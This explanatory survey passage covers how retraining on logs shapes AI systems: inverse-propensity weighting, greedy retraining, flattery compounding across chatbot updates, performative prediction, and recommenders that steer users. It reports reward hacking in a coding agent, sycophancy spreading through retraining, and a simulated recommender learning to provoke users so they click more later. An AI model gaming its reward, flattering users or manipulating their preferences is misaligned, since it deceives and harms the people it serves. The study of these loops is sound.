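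Other developers have had the same problem with answers that run past a length limit. Some leave these answers out of training because an unfinished answer is hard to judge. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, found that models trained this way wrote longer and longer answers that approached the limit.

Leaving out 30% of overlong answers lengthened the output about as fast as leaving out all of them. The best results came from excluding an overlong answer only if it wasn't wrong and didn't repeat itself. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that discarding overlong answers made a model's answers to short and medium-length reasoning problems clearer and more accurate, but helped little on the longest problems. Cursor saw no gain from discarding in small trials and kept the overlong runs when it trained its next model, according to its *Composer 2 Technical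 Report* (2026).

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in real use than in simulation, but also harder to get away with, because users who are trying to get work done will object. Each hack then serves as a bug report. This holds only if the objections reach the training data. Cursor was discarding the broken calls, which were the records in which users had most reason to complain.

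### Correcting for the system's own choices

Engineers can correct a log for what the system chose to show, provided they know how likely each choice was. They divide each response by the probability that the system would make the choice it made. This is inverse-propensity weighting, and the propensity is that probability. For an action *a*, the estimated average reward over *N* viewers is

V(a) = (1/N) · Σ r_i / π(a | s_i)

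where the sum covers the viewers to whom the system showed *a*, r_i is the response of viewer *i*, and π(a | s_i) is the probability of showing *a* to that viewer. If the system shows a video to one in ten viewers of some kind, each of their responses counts ten times, to stand for the nine others who never saw it.

In this invented example, a site shows a football video mostly to football fans. Among people who see it, half the fans and a tenth of everyone else click on it.

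| | Fans | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Probability of showing the video | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| Times shown | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Clicks | 200 | 5 | 205 |
| Clicks after weighting | 250 | 50 | 300 |

The raw click rate is 205 out of 450, or 46%, which overstates interest among all viewers. Weighting gives 300 clicks per 1,000 viewers, or 30%, which is the rate the site would get if it showed the video to everyone.

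The correction becomes unreliable when probabilities are small. The estimate for the 500 viewers who aren't fans rests on only five clicks. Chance could easily have made that three or seven, which would move the estimate from 50 clicks to 30 or 70. If the site showed them the video with a probability of one in a thousand, the log would usually contain no showings to this group, and a single click would count as 1,000 clicks from 500 people. A policy that chooses among a million videos gives most of them tiny probabilities. Engineers often cap the weights for this reason, which makes the estimates steadier but brings back some of the bias.

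Weighting can't help when the probability is zero, because there is nothing to weight. If a site never shows the football video to a certain group, its log can't reveal whether they would like it. Weighting also can't restore records that engineers have deleted, so it wouldn't have helped with Composer's broken calls. And it doesn't change the reward, so a system rewarded for clicks is still rewarded only for clicks.

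### Recommenders that learn from their own logs

Chaney and colleagues simulated what happens when engineers ignore the problem. They created communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user consumed one item. They compared four common kinds of recommender with one that recommended at random and an ideal one that knew each user's tastes. In one version they trained each recommender once, after 50 steps. In the other they trained it at every step after the tenth, on all the data so far.

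To measure how alike users' behaviour had become, the study paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. It then compared this figure with the one under ideal recommendations. After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal, then drifted back. With repeated training, all four recommenders made users more alike than their tastes justified, with no benefit to users, and the effect kept growing with further rounds. Users who benefited less from the recommendations tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to their neighbours'.

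Since tastes couldn't change in this simulation, the convergence must have come from what the recommenders offered and learned. The simulation demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but it doesn't measure any real site. Unlike real users, the simulated users knew almost exactly how much they would enjoy an item before choosing it. The work is from 2017, and its recommenders were much simpler than today's.

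A log can also entrench the recommender that produced it, because researchers often test new recommenders by how well they predict the logged choices. Chaney and colleagues point out that this favours systems similar to the original. Their example is MovieLens, a film site that recommends what similar users liked. Many researchers compare recommenders on its data, which probably favours methods that work like the site's own. In a preliminary trial, weighting the records made simulated users less alike and served them better. Chaney and colleagues advise companies at least to record which recommender was running when each choice was made, since later corrections depend on it.

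### Exploration and greedy retraining

A system can't correct a wrong estimate of an option it never tries. Trying options to learn about them is called exploration. A greedy system doesn't explore and always picks the option with the best record so far.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes a classic example of how this fails. A greedy system has two options and has tried each once. Suppose the better one succeeds 70% of the time and the other 50%. There is a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) that the better option failed on its one trial and the worse one succeeded. The better option then has an average of 0, and the worse one's average will stay above 0 however often it fails. The system therefore never returns to the better option, and loses 0.2 successes per use on average for as long as it runs.

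More trials at the start make this less likely but don't rule it out. Users' own exploration may not prevent it either, even though people often try several prompts and keep the best result. The researchers studied a model where each user makes a few attempts, sees the results of all earlier users and cares only about their own session. They proved that for any fixed session length, there is some chance that users as a group give up on the better option for good. An individual has little reason to keep testing an option that looks bad just to help later users.

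Greedy learning doesn't always fail. If results involve no luck and each user needs only one good result from two attempts, the first user tries both options and everyone then knows how well each one works. Variety among users can also help, because the system makes different choices for different people and so tries some options it would otherwise have skipped. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) found that greedy learning fails in almost all instances of several standard problems, but that it can succeed or fail when the system sees information about each case before choosing. Recommenders see such information, so the two-option example may overstate their risk.

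Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (2026), apply this reasoning to AI models that companies retrain on conversations with users. In their model, users adapt to the AI, prompts only partly reveal what users want, and the company retrains greedily. The users and the AI have the same aims, so nobody is exploiting anyone and the reward isn't a flawed proxy. The researchers still found that the system has some chance of settling on an outcome worse than the best available in every version of the problem, and that in some versions it can also deteriorate until it settles on something worse than where it started.

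An invented example shows how a chatbot could deteriorate. Most users who type "tidy this up" want light editing, and the chatbot initially provides it. One week, several of its edits happen to go badly, and retraining shifts it towards rewriting the whole text. Users notice and start typing the phrase only when they want a rewrite, making small corrections by hand. The new log is full of satisfied users and contains no evidence that the old behaviour served more people.

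The results show that such failures can happen even with shared aims, but they come from a simplified model and don't establish how often the failures happen at companies. They do imply that even with a better reward, the system would need data about options it currently rates as worse.

In the two-option example, a company could reserve 1% of uses for whichever option has the worse record. If the system has already found the better option, this reduces successes by 0.002 per use. If it is stuck on the worse option, the trials will eventually reveal a mistake that reduces successes by a hundred times as much. The trials are harder to justify when a failure hurts someone. The company could also keep part of the original model's behaviour in every round of retraining. *NOVA* (2026) proves for a simple model that retraining only on accepted outputs can shut out an option that was possible at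 first, and that anchoring each round to a fixed starting distribution prevents this.

Training can also reduce a model's tendency to explore. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen et al. (2026) trained language models on problems of this kind, where they had to learn by trial which option gave the highest reward. The trained models often scored better, but largely by exploiting what they had already learned, and they were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring too early and fail badly. Those trained to imitate an algorithm designed to explore outperformed it by exploring less.

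## How repeated retraining makes a behaviour grow and settle

An unwanted behaviour may be rare when it first enters a model, for instance through a gap in the log. If it receives slightly more approval than the alternatives, retraining can make it common, because each new version builds on the results of the last. How far it spreads depends on what engineers hold fixed between rounds and on how people respond to the changed model.

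### Growth by compounding

In an invented example, a chatbot flatters the user in 1% of its replies. Users approve of 66% of the flattering replies and 60% of the others, and the company trains each new version to imitate the approved replies. Out of 10,000 replies, users approve of 66 of the 100 flattering ones and 5,940 of the other 9,900. Flattery therefore makes up 66 of the 6,006 approved replies, or 1.1%, and the next version flatters users that often.

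An engineer would hardly notice the change from 1% to 1.1%, but it repeats at every update. The pattern is clearest in odds, meaning the number of flattering replies for each reply of any other kind:

new odds = old odds × 0.66 / 0.60 = old odds × 1.1

The odds of flattery start at 1 to 99, and each update multiplies them by 1.1. Flattery makes up half of all replies when the odds reach 1 to 1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.1 = 48.2 updates, so it passes half at the 49th. At one update every five hours, which is Cursor's pace for its coding agent, 49 updates take about ten days. At one a month, they take about four years. Most of the rise comes late. Flattery makes up 2.6% of replies after ten updates, 6.4% after twenty and 31% after forty.

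How fast flattery spreads depends on the ratio between the approval rates for flattering and other replies. If users approved of 61% of flattering replies instead of 66%, it would take about 278 updates for half of replies to be flattering. That is two months at Cursor's pace, or 23 years with one update a month.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about image generators. Services such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. Some of the chosen pictures end up in public datasets, which developers can use to train later models. The users' choices act as a reward, so nobody has to calculate one. In the paper's model, a user picks picture *x* with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) measures how much people like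 it. If users chose from a very large number of pictures, each round of retraining would multiply the probability of every picture by exp(r(x)), then rescale the probabilities so that they added up to 1. With four pictures on offer, one round can multiply a picture's probability by at most four.

Each round then raises the average of exp(r) by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The model can therefore change most while some of its pictures are much more popular than others. Eventually it produces only the most popular kind of picture that the first version could make.

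Ferbach and colleagues tried this on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier to stand in for users' taste. When they rewarded pictures that the classifier took for planes, the model produced little else after ten rounds of retraining. They then rewarded any picture that the classifier was confident about, without explicitly favouring any class. The classes' shares of the output still became more and more unequal, because the classifier's confidence varies from class to class.

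### Fixed and moving reference models

Developers who train chatbots by reward usually limit how much the training can change them. They choose a reference model, typically the version from before the reward training, and penalise the new model for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new model often gives replies that the reference would rarely give. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations of the method in its title (RLHF for short) still used this penalty as of 2026. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

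average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and λ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each reply *y* the probability

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / λ)

which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as tilting the reference towards high-reward replies. For the flattering chatbot, this multiplies the reference model's odds of flattery by exp(reward difference / λ).

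Suppose the reward is the approval rate, so the difference is 0.06, and let λ be 0.1. The multiplier is then exp(0.6), or 1.82, and a full round of training raises flattery from 1% to 1.8%. If engineers keep the same reference and reward, a second round gives 1.8% again, because the formula depends on the reference, not the latest model. If they reset the reference to the last deployed model before each round, the odds of flattery grow by a factor of 1.82 each time.

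| Round | Flattery with a fixed reference | Flattery with a reset each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 10% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 55% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 80% |

Engineers have good reasons to reset the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that, in a long training run on a small reasoning model, the penalty for diverging from the reference came to dominate and the updates shrank. Periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot let the model keep improving. But the reset also removes the limit on unwanted behaviour that earns reward.

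In theory, *t* rounds with resets have the same result as a single round against the original reference with a penalty of λ/t, so eight rounds at 0.1 are equivalent to one at 0.0125. In practice, the order of events can still matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a fixed reference whose penalty weakened to λ/i in round *i*. The two should match if every round runs to completion, but resets gave better results. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the model close to good replies found in the previous round.

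A fixed reference gives little protection if the penalty is weak compared with the reward difference. With λ at 0.01, flattery would jump from 1% to 80% in one round. Some training algorithms also build on the previous round even when the reference stays fixed. One is GRPO, which scores each answer against a group of others. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that a model's success rate under GRPO depends on both its rate in the previous round and the reference model's rate. If the rate settles, the level it reaches depends on how often the reference model succeeded.

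Engineers can also anchor a model by mixing outputs from the original version into each round's training data. In the first example, where approval multiplies the odds by 1.1, flattery would level off at 1.1% if original outputs made up half of the data, at 6.2% if they made up a tenth, and at 46% if they made up a twentieth. Ferbach and colleagues proved a limit on how far a model trained on such a mixture can drift. With four pictures to choose from, their proof applies when the chosen pictures make up less than a quarter of the training data. In their test with the confident classifier, chosen pictures accounted for a third of the data, and the ten classes stayed about equal while the reward still rose. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) adds that small errors in the reward can destabilise a loop only if it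 has no reference data.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculations for the chatbot assume that users approve of flattery just as much when it becomes common. Real users may enjoy an occasional compliment but tire of constant ones. The penalty formula also assumes that every round finds the best possible policy, which real training may not do. Under either formula, a behaviour that the first model never shows can't grow, because multiplying zero gives zero. In a real model, however, training on one behaviour can produce another. A rare behaviour can also drop out of a small log by chance.

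The reward may also improve between rounds. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model. In each round, the language model wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model, standing in for human judges, picked the better reply in each pair. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those picks, then trained the language model against it. In the first round, language models that moved far from their starting point got negative scores from the large reward model. In later rounds, the small reward model agreed with the large one more closely, because it had been trained on replies from language models optimised against the previous small reward model. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, when the language models still exploited some of the small reward model's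 errors.

Pooling the preference data from all rounds and restarting each round from the original model gave the best results. Policies that continued from the previous round's model exploited the reward model early and didn't recover. Their average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

These findings are encouraging about behaviour that a better reward model would score lower. They are less informative about flattery that people actually approve of, because a reward model that copied those people perfectly would still score it higher. The experiment did not test this case, since its simulated judge was right by definition.

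### When deployment changes the data

The discussion so far has assumed that users respond the same way whatever the model does. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when their responses depend on the model. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction influences the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

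Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, recount that Oskar Morgenstern thought the effect of forecasts on outcomes made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. On a plot of the outcome against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

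Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning with a distribution map, written D(θ), which assigns to each model θ the data that would result from deploying it. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data D. Retraining picks the model with the least error on the data that the current model θ_t has produced:

θ_(t+1) = argmin_θ Risk(θ, D(θ_t))

A stable point, which retraining leaves unchanged, satisfies

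θ_S = argmin_θ Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

The performative optimum is the model with the least error on the data that it would itself bring about:

θ_O = argmin_θ Risk(θ, D(θ))

A stable point has to beat other models only on the data its own deployment produces, while the optimum has to beat them when each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the basic framework has no memory, so deploying the same model always gives the same data. The framework therefore doesn't cover the earlier example of a viewer whose attention span wears down, though later work has extended the theory to such cases.

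Retraining is certain to reach a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most they can shift per unit of change in the model. The other two numbers describe the error measure. A high γ means that error rises steeply as a model moves away from the best fit, so each round of training has a clear best answer. A high β means that a small change in the data can strongly change the direction in which training pushes the model. Under this condition, each round multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on the latest data can't guarantee faster convergence than this.

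Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any part of the condition is missing, whether because the data are too sensitive, γ is zero, or no finite β exists. In one of their examples, retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, even though a stable point exists at 0.

Sometimes retraining has no stable point to settle at. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the forecast chance of congestion is at least 50%, and crowd onto it otherwise. A forecast of 0% fills the road, so retraining raises the forecast to 100%. That empties the road, and the next forecast is 0% again. The best forecast is exactly 50%, which is still wrong by 50 percentage points. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most proofs of convergence rule out abrupt changes in behaviour like the one at 50%, although they are common in practice. Ranked lists are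 likely to produce them, since a tiny change in two scores can swap the first and second items.

### A forecast that comes true

The next example is also invented. A site forecasts the chance *f* that viewers will click on a video, and displays the video more prominently when the forecast is higher. The click rate is therefore

0.2 + 0.5 · f

After each round, the site replaces its forecast with the click rate just measured. Starting from 0, the forecast goes to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, halving its distance to 0.4 at each step. The sensitivity is 0.5, and γ and β are both 2 if the site measures error by squaring it, so the condition holds.

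At 0.4 the forecast is correct, because 40% of viewers click, so further retraining doesn't change it. But only 20% would click if the site didn't promote the video. The latest log contains no sign of this, because everyone in it saw the promoted version. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs".

The site's average squared error at this point is 0.24. (A click counts as 1 and no click as 0, so the sum is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4².) If the site forecasts 0 instead, it stops promoting the video, the click rate falls to 20%, and the error is 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. This forecast is false, since one viewer in five still clicks, but it scores better than the true one because it makes clicks rarer. For any forecast *f*, the error is 0.2 + 0.1*f*, so 0 is the performative optimum.

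### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of improving such a score. If φ is the current model and θ a possible replacement, then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the replacement's error on today's data, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in error that comes from changing the data, and making it negative is steering. For the video, with 0.4 as the current forecast:

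| | Forecast 0.4 | Forecast 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on today's data, with 40% clicking | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Change in error because the click rate changes | 0 | −0.20 |
| Error after deployment | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Ordinary retraining would not choose the forecast of 0, because it looks much worse on the existing data. If someone deployed it anyway, further retraining would move the forecast back towards 0.4. But a company that deployed both forecasts and kept the one with the lower error would pick 0.

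Which way the forecasts push the click rate depends on how they are scored. If the company rewarded clicks instead of accuracy, the highest-scoring forecast would be 1, which is also false but would raise the click rate to 70%.

Steering can also exaggerate differences between people. An example from Perdomo and colleagues can be read as describing two groups of viewers; the numbers here are again invented. Without any influence from the forecasts, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would click. Each percentage point by which a forecast is above or below 50% moves that group's click rate 0.3 points in the same direction. Retraining settles on forecasts of about 64% and 36%, which match the real rates. Squared error is lowest with forecasts of 75% and 25%, which make the real rates 67.5% and 32.5%. Those forecasts are wrong, but they make the groups more predictable, so the squared error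 falls from 0.230 to 0.225.

The gap between a stable point and the optimum is small when the feedback is weak. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it is at most 2Lε/γ, where *L* is how fast the error can change with the data. For the video, this bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.4. If promotion had a tenth of the effect, so that the click rate was 0.2 + 0.05*f*, retraining would settle at 0.211, close to the optimum of 0.194.

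A company can easily check whether a model has reached a stable point by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the company can't test for the optimum this way, because that would require knowing how people would respond to every other model. If retraining has stopped changing a model, its engineers know only that the model suits the data it produces.

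The more a company can influence people, the more it can gain by steering them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this influence performative power and discuss a calculation for Google Search. In online experiments, consistently moving the top result down the page diverted up to 66% of its traffic. Suppose a price-comparison site gets 80% of its search visitors from Google and ranks first or second for 70% of those. Allowing for a weaker effect in second place, Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic. Some of the inputs are assumptions, and the experiments measured where people clicked, not whether their tastes changed. Their survey also describes a simple model in which personalised predictions increase performative power and competition between two interchangeable services removes it.

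### Older data, penalties and the pace of retraining

Reusing old data can make retraining settle in more cases. Khorsandi and colleagues trained each new model on the average of the last two rounds' data instead of the latest alone. Under a condition closely related to the one above, ordinary retraining is guaranteed to settle only if a measure of feedback strength stays below 1. Averaging two rounds raised this limit to about 1.155. Averaging more rounds also works, but two gave the best guarantee so far. The method has the same stable points as ordinary retraining, so it helps a model settle but does not improve the result.

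Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that deploying after every small update works well when feedback is weak. When feedback is strong, models settle faster if engineers gather more data and train for longer between deployments.

*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) examines retraining with penalties and plain retraining, which has none. In a simple problem where deployment shifts only the average of the data, plain retraining finds the best model. If deployment also changes the spread of the data, plain retraining settles on a worse one. When a unit change in the model moves both the average and the spread by 0.5, the error at the stable point is twice the lowest possible. Plain retraining also never fully settles if each round uses the same limited number of records, because chance variation keeps moving the model.

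Adding a gradually increasing penalty for departing from the previous model stopped the wandering but didn't move the stable point. To reach the optimum in the harder problem, Kabra and Patel needed a penalty that pulled the model towards a fixed value, whose strength they calculated from quantities that companies don't normally know.

The contrast between moving and fixed references for a chatbot also appears in the video example. If the site sets each forecast halfway between the measured click rate and its previous forecast, starting from 0, the forecast rises to 0.1, then 0.175, then 0.23, and still settles at 0.4, only more slowly. If the site instead sets each forecast halfway between the click rate and a fixed value of 0, the forecast rises to 0.1, then 0.125, and settles at 0.133. Whether that is an improvement depends on the fixed value, because a halfway pull towards 1 would have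 made the forecast settle at 0.8.

### Daily retraining at Taobao

The Chinese shopping service Taobao retrains a model every day on the clicks that its own suggestions attract. Xu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *AIGQ*, describe the system, which suggests searches on the home page before the shopper has typed anything. A language model writes the suggestions. Part of its reward comes from a second model, which predicts whether the shopper will click. Each day, engineers update the click model on the newest logs, then continue training the previous day's language model against the updated predictions:

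φ_(T+1) ← Train(φ_T, D_T)

π_(T+1) ← RL(π_T, reward from φ_(T+1))

Here φ is the click model, π is the language model and D_T is the log of day *T*. Other parts of the reward restrain the language model by favouring suggestions that resemble reference searches, penalising near-duplicates and limiting length. The engineers also cap the reward for predicted clicks.

In a ten-day A/B test, the version with daily updates consistently got a higher click rate than the one without. A separate thirty-day test of the whole system raised orders attributed to the suggestions by 10.3% and the share of users returning within a week by 3.7%. Xu and colleagues credit the daily updates with keeping the model in line with shoppers' latest interests. Orders are better evidence of this kind of learning than clicks, since people pay for what they order. But the suggestions also influence what shoppers search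 for, and their clicks feed the next day's click model. A comparison of click rates can't separate learning what shoppers want from influencing what they search for.

Suggestions narrowed somewhat in tests on stored data. Before training by reward, one version of the language model suggested searches from 7.5 product categories on average. This fell to 4.7 with a standard reward method and to 6.7 with the method Taobao adopted. Those figures come from single training runs, so they don't show whether variety keeps falling as the daily updates accumulate. Ten days would be a short time to test this, because at one update a day the flattery in the first example would grow from 1% to only 2.6% in that time, and would pass 50% after seven weeks.

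## Whether recommenders change the users they learn from

Taobao's higher click rate could reflect better learning or influence over shoppers, and the same doubt applies to any recommender that learns from the people it serves. Researchers have modelled how a recommender might affect users whose tastes change. Testing whether real people change in this way takes experiments, which have so far found much smaller effects than the models.

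### A model in which clicks feed interest

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user by a level of interest μ in each item, where an item can be one video or a whole category. The chance *p* that the user clicks on an item they see is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

which is 50% when μ is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 27% when it is −1. A click raises interest in the item by a small amount δ, and a skip lowers it by δ. On average, each showing therefore changes interest by

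δ · (2p − 1)

The average change in interest is positive if the user clicks more than half the time and negative otherwise, so likes and dislikes both grow. If δ is 0.01 and interest moves at its average rate, 500 showings raise an item's chance of a click from 73% to about 99%, or lower it from 27% to below 1%. If the user starts out indifferent, a few chance clicks can decide which way their interest goes.

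The paper calls a user's interests degenerate if they move without limit from where they began. It measures the distance ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ by squaring the change in interest for each item, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Degeneracy is weak if

lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞

and strong if

lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞

in both cases with probability 1 as time *t* goes on forever. Under weak degeneracy, interests eventually pass any distance you care to name, but they may come back. Under strong degeneracy they go and don't return.

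Jiang and colleagues prove that showing an item endlessly leads to weak degeneracy if the user's interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling when it is below. This is less alarming than it sounds, because even a user whose interest tends back towards zero can meet the condition, since a very unlikely run of clicks or skips will eventually happen. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest has a maximum size and that extreme interests keep becoming more extreme at some minimum average rate.

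The researchers then simulated a site with 100 items that showed the user five at each of 5,000 steps. They ranked five recommenders by how fast each drove the user's interests away from the starting point, averaging the results over 30 runs.

| Speed of drift | Recommender | How it picks five items |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest, by far | Optimal oracle | Highest δ |
| Second | Oracle | Highest true interest at the moment |
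| Third | Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record, then takes the highest draws |
| Fourth | Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Unseen items first, then the best click rates, with a bonus for items it has rarely shown |
| Slowest | Random | By chance |

With every recommender except the random one, both the showings and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

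### Accuracy, exploration and new items

The two oracles, which make no errors, narrowed the user's interests the most. The plain oracle keeps showing the items the user already likes best. Those items get the most clicks, and each click raises the user's interest further. A less accurate recommender shows a wider range of items, so interest in each one changes more slowly.

A little exploration made users' interests drift faster under the oracle. Without exploration, the oracle tends to keep showing the items that started out on top, even if interest in another item would grow faster. When Jiang and colleagues added a small random error to its ranking, it sometimes showed such an item, which could then climb into the top five. Larger errors slowed the drift again by spreading recommendations across more items. Even random recommendations didn't stop it, because users keep seeing each item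 in a fixed pool of 100.

New items can stop the drift in users' interests. If they arrive at least in proportion to the number of showings, a site can limit how often anyone sees each one. Jiang and colleagues tested this over 10,000 steps, with pools that grew from 100 items to either 600 or 50,100. The slower growth was enough to halt the drift under random recommendations and almost enough under UCB. Thompson sampling needed the faster growth. The two oracles caused drift in every case, because they concentrate on a few items. In pools of fixed size, a larger pool sped up the drift the oracles caused, since it was more likely to include items in which interest grew fast. A growing catalogue also may not help if the items are categories, because adding a thousand football videos a day doesn't add a new category.

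All of this drift comes from the assumption that clicks raise interest. In a simpler version in the paper's appendix, if the current level of interest is μ, the next is (1 + *k*)μ + b, and interest settles at −b/*k* whenever *k* is between −2 and 0. The viewer in the first section whose attention span levelled off at 2 follows this rule, with *k* at −0.5. Even the main simulation included negative values of δ, which it drew from between −0.01 and 0.01. With a negative δ, a click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a song, and interest in such items tends back towards zero.

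The model is therefore useful for comparing recommenders if interests reinforce themselves, but it is not evidence that they do. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues of the film site MovieLens, which found that both the recommendations and the films people engaged with became less varied over time. That fits the model, but people's tastes may also narrow without a recommender.

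### User tampering

Apart from the optimal oracle, these recommenders pick whatever looks best now. More worryingly, a recommender trained on long-term reward could give up some clicks today to make a user click more later. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this form of steering "user tampering". Tampering is "learnable" if the recommender can raise its reward by changing users' opinions. The recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

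Their simulated site offers articles from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and makes 30 recommendations to each user in turn. One of the five kinds of user, the "strong left" user, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever the site shows users an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

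The recommender learned by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much total reward each choice leads to in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Opposing articles didn't have this effect on centrists, and the recommender showed them what they already preferred.

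This strategy increases total clicks only if the reward covers enough recommendations. Suppose eight right-wing articles raise the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to 60% (the 60% is invented). Over 30 recommendations, showing the right-wing articles first gets 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.6 = 14 clicks on average, against 12 for showing left-wing articles throughout. Over 15 recommendations, it gets 5 clicks against 6. The two strategies get the same number of clicks over 20 recommendations, so training a recommender on shorter stretches would not favour provoking the user.

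Tampering earned little extra reward in the simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source. It earned similar rewards with far less provocation. This is reassuring because it suggests a safer policy would sacrifice little reward, but the recommender still learned to tamper each time they repeated the training.

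A harder objection is that the simulation was unusually easy for the recommender. It had only three sources to choose from, and opposing articles always pushed users the same way. This form of Q-learning is also certain to find the best policy eventually in a small problem. Real recommenders face far too many situations to learn about each one separately, and the approximate methods they use might never learn to influence users this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simpler method for this reason, and describe their simulation as "highly abstracted" from real systems.

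### Estimating a shift before deployment

Ideally, a company would know how a recommender affects people's preferences before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model of users on old logs. The model infers each user's preferences from their past choices and predicts how those preferences will change with what they see next. Engineers can then test a new recommender on these simulated users and see how their preferences change.

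To judge changes in users' preferences without defining which ones are bad, the paper uses two reference points that seem fairly safe: the preferences a user started with, and those the user would have developed under random recommendations. It then estimates how much engagement the recommended items would have earned from a user with each set of preferences. A recommender that gets high engagement only from users whose preferences it has changed will score badly.

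The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences shift towards whatever they expect the site to offer. Users with certain preferences made more predictable choices, which made them easier to satisfy. One recommender was optimised for immediate engagement, a second for long-term engagement, and a third for long-term engagement plus the two safety scores.

| Engagement judged by | Immediate | Long-term | Long-term with safety scores |
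|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by making users' preferences converge. Its recommendations scored slightly below zero when measured against what those users had originally liked. The recommender that pursued only immediate engagement shifted preferences in the same direction, but less far, so making a system short-sighted reduces the problem without removing it. Adding the safety scores lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower engagement, but it is a drop of about 30%, which is large enough for a company to notice.

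Those figures come from recommenders trained and judged with full access to the artificial users, whereas a real company would have only a model of its users. When the researchers trained and judged the recommenders with a model learned from 7,500 short histories, the safer one still ranked higher. But the model overestimated the less safe one's total score across the three measures, putting it at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. This may be because the model had to predict how users would react to sequences of items that no earlier recommender had shown them.

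The reference points are also debatable. If someone comes to love jazz through a music service, both scores may penalise the service for it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes. They also say they set up the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate users, which real settings may not reward.

### Separating users' choices from the recommender's effect

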